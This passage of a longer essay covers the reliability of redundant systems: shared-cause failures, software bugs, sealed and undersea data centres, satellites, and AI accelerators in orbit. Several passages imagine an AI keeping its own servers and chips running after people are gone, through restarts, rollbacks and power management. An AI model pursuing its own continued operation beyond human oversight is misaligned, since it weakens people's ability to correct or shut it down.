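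Repair also depends on detecting the failure. *Active Redundant Systems*, a guide from the software company PTC, gives the example of two parallel units that each last 1,000 hours on average. Together they last 1,500 hours without repair and a million hours if each repair takes half an hour. The guide calls this an ideal case because it assumes that every failure raises an alarm. A server with silent data corruption raises no alarm, so it could remain in service until a second one failed.

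These formulas are the same whether a person, a robot or a program does the repair. But μ is zero for a broken unit unless something can replace the broken part.

### Failures with a shared cause

All the formulas so far assume that units fail independently. That assumption does not hold in a common-cause failure, where one cause disables several redundant components at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the development of methods to study such failures, since one event could disable several safety systems in a reactor.

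The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which Cannon and colleagues trace to a 1975 report by Fleming. It divides each unit's failure rate λ into two parts. A fraction β of the failures hits all the units at once, at the rate βλ, and the remaining failures hit one unit at a time, at the rate (1 − β)λ. However quickly the single failures are repaired, the first shared failure stops the system, so:

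MTTF ≤ 1/(βλ)

With a five-year average life and a β of 5%, the limit is 5/0.05, or 100 years. Faster repair gets the trio closer to this limit but never past it:

| Average repair time | Trio's MTTF, no shared failures | Trio's MTTF, 5% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 1 month | 54 years | 37 years |
| 1 week | 220 years | 71 years |
| 1 day | 1,500 years | 94 years |
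| 1 hour | 37,000 years | 99.8 years |

Cannon and colleagues describe experiments that show the effect in real circuits. Engineers tripled a circuit on a programmable chip and introduced one fault at a time, clearing each before the next. This imitates instant repair, so the tripled circuit should never have failed if its copies were fully independent. But 2,037 of about 29 million faults made the voted output wrong. The tripled circuit was 51 times less sensitive to faults than the original, whereas the independent model predicts an unlimited improvement.

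Designers can reduce shared failures. In a later test on another circuit, tripling alone reduced sensitivity to faults by a factor of 730, and a layout that removed many of the shared weak points raised that factor to about 11,000. The second factor is based on only three failures in 2.4 million trials, so the true value could plausibly be between about 4,000 and 50,000.

Many things could make a data centre's components fail together. *Common Cause Failures (2005)*, a set of course notes, lists cooling problems, fuel shortages, bad fuel, manufacturing flaws, floods, faulty maintenance procedures and human error. Identical software is another shared cause. If people left, maintenance mistakes would stop, but so would fuel deliveries for the generators. A β of 5% is only an example, and the model's constant rate doesn't fit a cause that is certain to occur. If a data centre's power runs out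 after a month, all its servers stop then, however many there are.

The 100-year limit doesn't depend on the number of units either. With fast repair, a thousand parallel units would have the same limit as three, because one shared failure stops them all. Without repair, the same 5% of shared failures would shorten the average life of the thousand units only from 37 years to about 32, because the units would usually all fail individually before a shared failure occurred. Designers can overcome a high component count by adding more components in the right arrangement, but the lack of repair and any cause of failure that all the units share still limit the system's life.

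## Software bugs and why copies do not protect against them

Software bugs can disable many redundant units at once, and they are harder to avoid than most other causes of such failures. A flood may spare the servers on the upper floors, but 10,000 servers running copies of the same program all have the same bugs. Whether the servers fail at the same time depends on what triggers a bug and how many of them encounter the trigger together.

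### How software fails

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are present from the start and remain throughout its life. The program fails when it receives an input that activates one of them. The failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably.

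Suppose that each input has a small probability p of making the program fail. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its failure rate λ is Kp per hour and its mean time to failure (MTTF) is 1/(Kp) hours. A program that handles ten inputs a second and fails on one in a billion would run for about three years between failures, on average.

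On 12,500 servers that all handle different requests, this program would fail about 11 times a day, on one server at a time. The other servers would keep working, so copies would help just as they do with hardware faults. Copies stop helping when many servers meet the same trigger, which can happen if they all reach the same date or install the same faulty update. A trigger can also reach servers one after another, if a request crashes one server and the software that distributes requests then sends it to another, which crashes too.

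### Bugs that appear once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often individual bugs cause trouble. As Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, explains, Adams analysed the design errors that customers had reported in IBM's software from 1975 to 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. (Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe this as a third of the faults, which is not quite the same as a third of the reports.)

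Such rare bugs were found because many customers ran the same software. A bug that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about once a year across 5,000 machines.

Rare bugs matter because a large program has many of them. Ladkin puts good practice in 2004 at less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code, and the best documented project he mentions had one per 25,000 lines. If a program contains 1,000 bugs that each appear once in 5,000 years, it fails every five years on average. A cluster of 12,500 servers running it would have nearly seven failures a day, mostly from different bugs and on different servers.

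Fenton and Neil (1999) note in *Software metrics* that Adams also found that a small proportion of a program's faults causes most of its failures. Fixing those few faults makes the program much more reliable, but each later fix helps less. In an example Littlewood and Strigini give from tests of a military command system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

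People have usually fixed the most frequent bugs in software that has run for years on many machines. If people left, the remaining bugs would stay until something else fixed them, but most would rarely appear.

### Bugs that disappear on a restart

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, examined failures reported by customers of Tandem, which made computers with a backup for every important part. His records covered more than 2,000 systems over seven months, or over 1,300 years of operation. Customers reported 166 failures, which Gray believed was about half the true number. He excluded failures from new products with recurring problems and from systems without duplicate disks, and analysed the remaining 107.

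Hardware redundancy had worked very well. Gray estimated that the systems had about 50,000 hardware faults, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. Software caused 25% of the 107 failures, and system administration, which includes operation and maintenance, caused 42%. Some technicians typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module. Removing people would prevent those mistakes but would also end the maintenance, which Gray estimated made the systems about 100 times more available.

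Gray guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs. To explain why they caused so few failures, he distinguished two kinds. A "Bohrbug" causes a failure every time the program repeats the same operation, so testers usually find it before customers do. A "Heisenbug" causes a failure only under conditions that rarely recur, such as two parts of a program changing the same data in an unlucky order. After a failure of this second kind, the operation will probably succeed if the program restarts from a clean state.

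To test this idea, Gray looked at the error logs of the printing software on several dozen systems. Each printing process had a backup. When a process detected an error, it stopped and the backup retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the backup.

That is a small sample from one mature program, and other records are less favourable. Gray cites a study of IBM's operating system in which about 90% of software faults had a recovery routine, and those routines worked 76% of the time. Recovery at those rates would roughly triple the time between failures. Gray says it would quadruple, but his figure ignores the faults that had no routine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports that in Meta's training job on about 32,000 GPUs, restarting the server usually cleared faults in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Those faults caused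 39 of the 678 interruptions, though some of the faults may have come from hardware.

Identical copies of software can therefore protect against Heisenbugs, but not Bohrbugs, and only if the copies are not all in the same state. Gray warns that two processors running the same instructions in lockstep, a common defence against hardware faults, will hit the same bug together and fail in the same way. A backup that starts afresh or a copy at another site does better because its conditions differ slightly.

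### Different programmers, the same mistakes

If identical copies share their bugs, one remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, the correct answer should lack a majority on about three inputs in a million.

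In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

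Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

Voting would still have helped. The table shows results for a vote among three randomly chosen versions, calculated from the published counts on the assumption that the vote fails whenever at least two of them are wrong.

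| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 702 |
| Three versions voting, as measured | 37 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | 1.1 |

Three versions would have failed about 19 times less often than one, compared with more than 600 times less often if their failures had been independent. The 19-fold improvement corresponds to a β of about 5% in the beta-factor model of shared failures.

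Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them and see whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer because of rounding. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the common mistakes.

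Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson never concluded that the method doesn't work, and warned that their result might not extend to other programs. The programs they tested were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and written by students. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later suggested that small changes in how the programmers work would not remove many of the faults that make versions fail together.

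N-version programming was expensive, but language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions from the same specification (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). If one model writes all of them, its misunderstandings may appear in every version, as the students' did.

### Why testing cannot rule out a rare bug

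Aircraft makers often have to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Butler and Finelli asked how long it would take to confirm a similar rate by testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means one failure every ten billion hours. The tester runs one or more copies of the system on realistic inputs and waits for the first failure.

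| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

For a rate of one failure every billion hours, each wait would be a tenth as long. A reliable estimate also requires more than one failure, so a proper test would take longer.

Engineers could instead fix each bug they find and project how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program in which testers had found six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Writing several versions of the program would require just as much testing, because testers would have to confirm that the versions almost never fail together.

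Running a large AI cluster also tests its software. A cluster of 12,500 servers accumulates about 110 million hours of operation a year, and a billion in about nine years. The servers receive so many requests that they can reveal a bug that depends on unusual ones, but a bug that first appears after ten years of continuous running will stay hidden until a server has run for that long.

An AI cluster also doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. If a server crashes, it can usually restart, and the others can take over its work. A bug that stopped all the servers and kept them stopped would matter more. Testing can make such a bug less likely but can't rule it out.

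### Failures that come with running time

Although software doesn't wear out, a running program's memory can change in ways that eventually stop it. In a memory leak, the program reserves memory for a task and never releases it. A server that leaks one kilobyte per request and handles 100 requests a second loses 8.6 gigabytes a day. If it has 500 gigabytes to spare, it runs out after about 58 days.

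A restart frees the memory, so engineers sometimes schedule restarts. For example, operators of some telephone exchanges occasionally rebooted the computers to bring them back to full capacity. An AI could restart its servers a few at a time so that the others keep running.

Counters can also overflow. A signed 32-bit counter can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, so one that goes up every hundredth of a second overflows after 248.6 days. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous electrical power. A software counter in each of the aircraft's four main generator control units would overflow at that point and make the unit shut off its generator. If all four units had been switched on together, they would shut off their generators at the same moment, possibly in flight. The agency's interim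 remedy was to switch the power off and on regularly, which reset the counters to zero.

Restarting a device does not reset a counter that the device saves. In 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) warned customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. That number is 2^15, one more than a signed 16-bit counter can hold. After the failure, neither the drive nor its data could be recovered. Companies often keep copies of their data on several drives, but drives that went into service together would fail at almost the same time. Customers had to install new firmware before the drives reached the limit.

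During a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, a firmware bug put storage drives into read-only mode, so they couldn't save new data. Meta's software detected the affected servers and removed them, but spare servers with the same firmware would have the same bug.

Without a fix, an AI could avoid the Boeing fault by restarting the units on different days. It could preserve some of the HPE drives by leaving them switched off, because their counters record only hours of use, but this would not extend the life of the others.

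### Software that must keep changing

The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how IBM's large operating system changed between releases, and from the 1970s onwards he proposed several "laws" of software evolution. The first is that a program in real-world use must keep changing or it becomes less and less satisfactory. Another is that these changes make the program more complex unless somebody works to simplify it.

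Lehman's laws apply to programs that are part of some human activity. These programs don't decay, but they need updates when the world around them changes, as payroll software does when the tax rules change. The laws don't apply to a program with a complete and fixed specification, such as one that multiplies matrices.

Unattended software would still face this pressure to change, because the cloud company would replace its servers and change the interfaces its customers use, and the AI would have to adapt. Most of the pressure would disappear on unattended hardware, because nobody would ask for new features, change the law or release a new operating system.

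Some changes would still come from within the cluster. As servers failed, the software would have to run on fewer machines and in untested combinations. Security certificates, which computers use to confirm each other's identity, would expire. Some older software counts the seconds since 1970 in a signed 32-bit number, which will overflow in January 2038 on every copy at the same time. A self-sufficient AI would face more change, because new chips need new drivers, though it could choose when to introduce them.

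Leaving software alone also prevents some failures. In Gray's records, a third of all failures came from new products with recurring problems, and maintenance caused a third of the rest. However, a Tandem study he cites found that a high percentage of failures came from known bugs whose fixes existed but were not yet installed. He concluded that operators get contradictory advice to change nothing and to install every fix immediately. For software, he reports a compromise of installing a fix only if the bug is causing failures and otherwise waiting for a well-tested release.

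### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

All these failures eventually stop something, but a bug in an AI system can also make its answers worse while every server appears to work. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three such bugs. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips.

The earliest bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the software spread requests among servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

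On 25 August a wrong setting on the TPU servers began to corrupt Claude's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to calculated probabilities. The wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious mistakes.

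A change released the same day to the software that chooses the tokens exposed a bug in the TPU compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this bug. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

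| Bug | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix ready on 4 September, in place across Anthropic's own service by 16 September | 30 to 42 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 25 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 10 to 18 days |

Anthropic learned of the problems mainly from users' complaints. Its own tests did not show the decline clearly, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it appeared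 or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

An AI on its own would have no users to complain, so it would have to notice for itself that its answers had become worse, while using the faulty software to judge them. It could give the same questions to copies on different hardware and compare the answers. Two of Anthropic's three bugs occurred only on TPUs, so copies on GPUs would have given better answers. However, language models normally choose tokens with some randomness, so the AI would have to compare many answers or switch the randomness off.

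### What each remedy removes

These cases suggest a pessimistic conclusion, because every copy of an AI depends on the same software, testing can't show that the software is free of fatal bugs, and even expert engineers may need weeks to find one. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has based an argument about the limits of AI on how brittle software is.

The reply is that engineers already have several remedies, and that these work on different kinds of bug:

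| Remedy | Bugs it can remove or avoid | Bugs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Heisenbugs, memory leaks and counters that go back to zero | Bohrbugs and counters that the device saves |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Bugs that a recent change introduced or exposed | Bugs that are also in the earlier version |
| Independently written versions | Mistakes that only a minority of the versions contain | Shared misunderstandings and errors in the specification |
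| Formal proof | Whole classes of programming error in the code it covers | Errors in the specification, in unproven code and in hardware |

Anthropic's three bugs show why one remedy is not enough. Restarting the servers would have fixed none of them, because each server would have started again with the same settings and code. Rollbacks ended the corrupted output and the wrong choice of tokens within days of diagnosis, but the misrouted requests required a fix to the routing software.

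An AI can roll back a change with little understanding of the bug. It only needs to detect that its answers got worse after the change. But if it rolls back a change for every small decline, it may also undo useful fixes.

In a formal proof, engineers show mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input, including those that no tester would try. Ladkin writes that such methods demonstrably eliminate whole classes of error but can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The company Praxis, which uses them, achieved a rate of one defect per 25,000 lines on a smart-card project of 100,000 lines, which implies about four defects. A proof also depends on the specification being right. If the students' specification had left out the 180-degree case, a proof would have confirmed that the faulty program was correct.

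The remaining bugs have a trigger that reaches every copy, survive a restart and are present in every saved version. The HPE drives had such a bug. Restarting them did not help, and every firmware version that customers already had contained the bug. An operator who had bought drives from two manufacturers, or installed them a year apart, would have kept some working for longer. Otherwise, somebody had to discover the limit, write new firmware and install it on each drive before it had run for 32,768 hours.

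## Computers that have run for years without repair

Engineers have put computers into sealed boxes, on the sea bed and in orbit, where no technician could reach them to replace failed parts. This makes it possible to measure how quickly failures accumulate without repair.

### Hamilton's sealed containers

James Hamilton's *An Architecture for Modular Data Centers* (2007) is a proposal from Microsoft to stop repairing hardware in ordinary data centres. A factory would fill a 20-foot shipping container with a thousand or more servers, test them and seal the container. Workers at the data centre would connect it to power, chilled water and the network and never open it. If a server failed, software would restart it and then reinstall its programs. If neither helped, the server would stay in its rack unrepaired. A container with 50 failed servers out of 1,000 would have 95% of its capacity.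 After three years, or perhaps five, the owner would send the container back to the manufacturer to refill.

Hamilton expected this to save money, since services could spend a quarter of a system's price on repairs over three years. Servers could also stand closer together without an aisle for technicians. He thought avoiding technicians' mistakes might matter even more than the savings, and cited a finding that human administrative error causes 20 to 50% of system outages. Gray also found many failures during maintenance in the records of Tandem computers. But Hamilton's paper is too optimistic in concluding that sealed containers would eliminate all downtime from administrative error. Sealing a container prevents only the mistakes people make while physically handling the hardware, and administrators can still type a wrong command or install a bad update remotely.

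Hamilton left open whether a container could hold enough spare servers. *Modular Data Centers* (Vishwanath, Greenberg and Reed, 2009) modelled a container that must still have 1,000 working servers after three years. If 10% of the servers fail each year, 72.9% (0.9³) survive three years, so the container has to start with about 1,370. Containers that start with that many would last three years on average, but roughly half would drop below 1,000 working servers sooner. A container would need about 1,425 servers to have a 99% chance of lasting three years, and about 2,870 to last ten years on average.

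In the model, keeping the spare servers off until they are needed saves only about 4% of the servers at a 10% failure rate, because most of them have to run from the start anyway. Better servers help more. Vishwanath and colleagues estimate a yearly failure rate of about 6% for servers with a second disk that copies the first, and at that rate 1,203 servers are enough.

They also added one part that can stop the whole container, such as a network switch, with a 5% chance of failing each year. They report that this shortens the container's average life by five months, although a constant 5% rate would shorten it by a little under three. By either figure, a single shared part does more harm than a few dozen dead servers.

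### Microsoft's undersea data centre

Microsoft later tested a sealed data centre on the sea bed. In 2018 it lowered a steel vessel with about 860 servers into the North Sea off Orkney, Scotland. A cable from the shore supplied power and a network connection, seawater cooled the servers, and dry nitrogen replaced the air inside. Nobody could open the vessel until Microsoft raised it on 9 July 2020. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick* page, the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

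The published counts differ slightly. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* gives six failures among 855 servers at sea (0.7%) and eight among 135 on land (5.9%), which matches the one-eighth ratio. Xataka On's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center Has Been a Success* gives the same failure counts but 864 servers at sea. TechRadar reports eight failures among the 855, which would make the undersea rate about one-sixth of the land rate.

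The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups had the same failure rate, a result this lopsided would occur in about one in 6,000 such experiments. But 14 failures are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and the true factor could plausibly be from about 2.5 to 30.

The cause is less clear. Fortune (2020) reported that the team credited the dry nitrogen, which doesn't corrode parts as oxygen does, and the absence of people to bump into things. The team had sent failed servers and air samples to Microsoft's headquarters to check. Noelle Walsh, Microsoft's head of cloud operations, later credited the nitrogen and the steady temperature of the sea, according to Xataka On. Because the experiment changed all three conditions together, it can't separate their effects. If the staff left an ordinary data centre, it would gain only one of the three, the absence of people. Its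 air would still contain oxygen and moisture, and nobody would change the air filters.

If failure rates stayed constant, the undersea servers would lose about 0.35% a year, and 97% would survive ten years. The land servers would lose about 3% a year, and 74% would survive. Both ten-year figures are best cases because two years is too short to show wear-out.

### Cables, probes and satellites

Engineers can also make each part so reliable that the system hardly needs spares. The first transatlantic telephone system, TAT-1, opened in 1956 with two cables, one for each direction. Each cable had 51 repeaters, which amplified the fading signal, and each repeater contained three vacuum tubes. Most of the repeaters lay so deep that they could be repaired only by ship, which would be slow and costly.

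A telephone call over TAT-1 needed all 102 repeaters, so they formed a series system. To have a 90% chance of running for 20 years without a failure, each repeater would need an MTTF of about 19,000 years. With tubes as good as ENIAC's, which had an MTTF of about 99 years, one of the 306 tubes would have failed every four months on average. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, therefore chose an old, proven tube design, tested the tubes for years and ran them gently. TAT-1 stayed in service until 1978.

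The two Voyager space probes, which NASA launched in 1977, were still sending data more than 45 years later. Each carries backup computers and a nuclear power source, but people have maintained their software throughout. In 2023 Voyager 1 began to send unreadable data. Engineers on Earth traced the problem to a failed memory chip, and in 2024 they moved the affected code to other parts of the memory. Without this fix, the fault would have ended the probe's scientific work.

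Fleet records are a better guide to how long such machines usually last than two famous survivors. *Satellite and satellite subsystems reliability* (Castet and Saleh, 2009) uses the records of 1,584 satellites launched between January 1990 and October 2008. A companion study, *Statistical Reliability Analysis of Satellites by Mass Category* (Dubos, Castet and Saleh, 2009), sorts 1,444 of the satellites from those years by mass and counts only failures that ended a satellite's service.

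Many of the satellites were still working when the records ended, and operators had retired others in working order. Dubos and colleagues accounted for these satellites with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method. It starts the estimated reliability at 1 and multiplies it by (n − 1)/n at each failure, where n is the number of satellites operating just before that failure. A satellite retired in working order is removed from n without counting as a failure.

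| Mass at launch | Satellites | Reliability after 6 months | Reliability past 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 kg | 415 | 96.8% | 91% |
| 500 to 2,500 kg | 554 | 98.7% | 94% |
| Over 2,500 kg | 475 | 98.3% | 87% |

These losses average about 0.5 to 1.2% a year, in a harsher environment than any data centre. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Satellites Operating from 1991-2020* (2023) finds that satellites have generally become more reliable over those 30 years.

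The results also bear on the argument from component count. Dubos and colleagues discuss a simple model in which heavier satellites have more components, and a satellite with n components, each of reliability R₀, has reliability R₀ⁿ, as in Lusser's law. Under this model, a small satellite should outlast a large one made of equally good parts. But small satellites were the least reliable for the first nine years, largely because many failed soon after launch. Large satellites were the least reliable after that, because they began to wear out at about seven years. Medium satellites were the most reliable throughout. The number of parts therefore did not determine which satellites lasted, although mass is only a rough stand-in for component count and heavier satellites often carry more redundancy.

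The study left out one group, the Iridium communication satellites, which shared a design. Many of them failed, mostly because of the system that controls their orientation and orbit, and including failures with a recurring cause would have distorted the results for other satellites of that size. Excluding them was sensible for estimating how long a typical satellite lasts. But a data centre full of identical servers resembles the Iridium fleet more than it resembles the varied satellites that remained in the sample.

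Satellites mostly use specially selected or hardened electronics, but in 2017 Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent two ordinary servers to the International Space Station. The company protected them mainly with software that slowed them down when conditions became dangerous. The servers worked until they returned to Earth in 2019, although several of their solid-state drives failed. Astronauts on the station could also have reached the servers if they needed repair.

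### AI chips in orbit

Several companies now want to run AI in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and repair is impractical. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out the traditional choice, radiation-hardened chips, for this purpose because they cost more, perform worse and are several generations behind commercial chips. These projects therefore test how long commercial accelerators last without technicians.

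Google's Project Suncatcher has published the most detailed tests. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) report exposing Google's Trillium TPU to a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. Radiation gradually degrades a chip by building up charge in its insulating layers, and single particles also flip bits. The team expects a chip behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium to absorb about 150 rad a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), or 750 rad over a planned life of five years.

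The chips tolerated accumulated radiation well. The memory attached to the TPU first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. One chip received 15,000 rad, a century's worth in that orbit, with no permanent failure from the accumulated dose. The beam delivered the radiation quickly, though, so the test did not measure the effects of five years of heat and use.

Bit flips are a bigger problem. The TPUs produced one silent error for about every 17 rad, which in orbit would be about nine errors per chip per year. If a chip answered one request a second, roughly one answer in three million would be affected, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable. But a training job on 10,000 chips would have a silent error every six minutes. On the ground, ByteDance's detector found one incident every eight days for a job of the same size, though the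 two counts aren't strictly comparable, since many single errors do no lasting harm to training. The job in orbit would also have an uncorrectable memory error every 15 minutes. The Google team says the effect on training needs further study.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends protecting the system in layers, with hardened parts for the functions that most need them and commercial accelerators, backed by checks and redundancy, for the rest. Software would correct memory errors, save checkpoints and repeat calculations more often in the parts of an orbit with more radiation. These measures do not replace failed chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that technicians now replace failed TPUs by hand, and that the simplest solution in space is to launch more chips than the task needs.

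By December 2026, only small tests of AI chips had flown in space. The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a small language model. *Space-CIM* (2026) lists this as the first use of an H100 in space. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite that carries four TPUs and should operate for about a year, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. The satellite took about three weeks to bring into operation. At the end of October, Google announced that its Gemma 4 model had written a haiku while running on one of the TPUs, as The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports. Tests of how heat and radiation in orbit affect the chips were still to come.

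Google's AI satellite generates at most one kilowatt, enough for one TPU at a time, and each session lasts about 20 minutes, according to Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*. Scripps News reports 15-minute sessions, after which the chips have to cool. Google plans to launch two larger satellites in 2027.

SpaceX's plans are far larger. It has permission from the US communications regulator to launch a million computing satellites, the first of them in 2027 (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Nvidia has designed a rack for them with 72 of its Rubin GPUs. International Business Times' *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy* (2026) reports that the rack weighs about 500 kg and includes features to recover from bit flips, and lists repairs among the remaining challenges.

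These flights can show that an accelerator works in orbit, but not how many would survive there for years. If TPUs failed permanently at a rate of 9% a year, Google's four TPUs would have a 70% chance of all lasting the year. Even if all four last the year, the true failure rate could be as high as 75% a year.

### What ends a chip's life

On the ground, chips wear out mainly through electromigration, the breakdown of insulators and repeated heating and cooling.

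In electromigration, the electrons flowing through a chip's tiny metal wires gradually push atoms along with them. Gaps form where atoms leave, until the wire breaks. Engineers estimate the average time this takes with Black's equation:

MTTF = A × j^(−n) × e^(E/(kT))

Here, j is the current per unit of cross-sectional area, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. E is the energy an atom needs to move, and A and n depend on the material and design. If n is 2, halving the current makes the wire last four times as long. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, cooling the wire from 85 to 65 °C makes it last nearly four times as long.

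In each transistor, an insulating layer a few atoms thick separates the control electrode from the channel that carries current. Voltage across this layer slowly creates defects. When enough of them line up, current leaks through and the transistor stops switching properly. Higher voltage and temperature speed this up, especially voltage.

Heating and cooling strain the solder joints between a chip and its circuit board, because the chip and the board expand by different amounts. After enough cycles, the solder cracks. The number of cycles before a joint cracks is roughly proportional to ΔT^(−m), where ΔT is the temperature swing. If m is 2, halving the swing gives four times as many cycles.

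An AI on unattended hardware could slow all three processes by running its chips at lower power. This would also reduce the strain on power supplies and let fans turn more slowly, which could help because power supplies and fans may wear out before the chips do. Switching a chip off stops electromigration but adds a temperature cycle each time, so long shutdowns are better than short ones.

### Do accelerators last five to seven years?

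AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote in a post that GPUs last about five to seven years, after which "they need to be replaced". If this is the average time to a random failure, 14 to 20% of the GPUs would fail each year. If it is the age at which they wear out, nearly all would work until then and most would fail soon after. It could also be the age at which owners prefer to buy faster hardware.

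Meta's training jobs give some evidence about random failures. During Llama 3's training, faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, equivalent to 9% of the GPUs per year. In the later job on about 32,000 GPUs, such faults caused 205 interruptions in roughly ten weeks, or about 3% per year. Both figures probably overstate permanent losses, since restarting fixes some of these faults. But they also exclude GPUs that operators removed between jobs or that failed without interrupting anything.

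The table shows how many units would survive without repair if each rate stayed constant.

| Basis for the rate | Loss per year | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick servers at sea | 0.35% | 98% | 97% |
| Natick control servers on land | 3% | 86% | 74% |
| GPU and memory interruptions, Meta's later job | 3% | 85% | 73% |
| GPU and memory interruptions, Llama 3 | 9% | 64% | 41% |
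| Average life of 7 years | 14% | 49% | 24% |
| Average life of 5 years | 20% | 37% | 14% |

Five to seven years is therefore too pessimistic an estimate of the average time to random failure in these jobs. The average works out to 11 years at the Llama 3 rate and about 31 years at the later job's rate.

Wear-out is harder to judge. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so even the oldest ones had been in use for only about four years by the end of 2026. The large satellites in the study by Dubos and colleagues showed little sign of wear-out before their seventh year, so a four-year record would have missed it. There are some early warnings on the ground, such as the ByteDance GPUs that began to make silent errors only after about a year. Chip designers also have little reason to pay for chips that last much longer than customers want.

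Customers have usually wanted three to five years of service from their servers. Hamilton chose three years for his containers, possibly five, and Vishwanath and colleagues derive the same range from the cost of hardware and the appeal of newer technology. Neither claims that servers stop working at that age. Five to seven years is a reasonable guess at how long an owner will keep a GPU, but it is weak evidence of when the GPU will fail. An AI that couldn't buy new chips would keep the old ones for as long as they worked.

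### One cooling loop, three cooling loops

A cooling failure may stop an unattended data centre before accelerator failures do. Suppose that accelerators fail permanently at a constant rate of 9% a year, and that a single loop of pumps, pipes and heat exchangers, with an MTTF of ten years, cools them all. After ten years, e^(−0.9), or 41%, of the accelerators still work, but the chance that the loop has survived is e^(−1), or 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the data centre has already stopped while many of its accelerators still worked.

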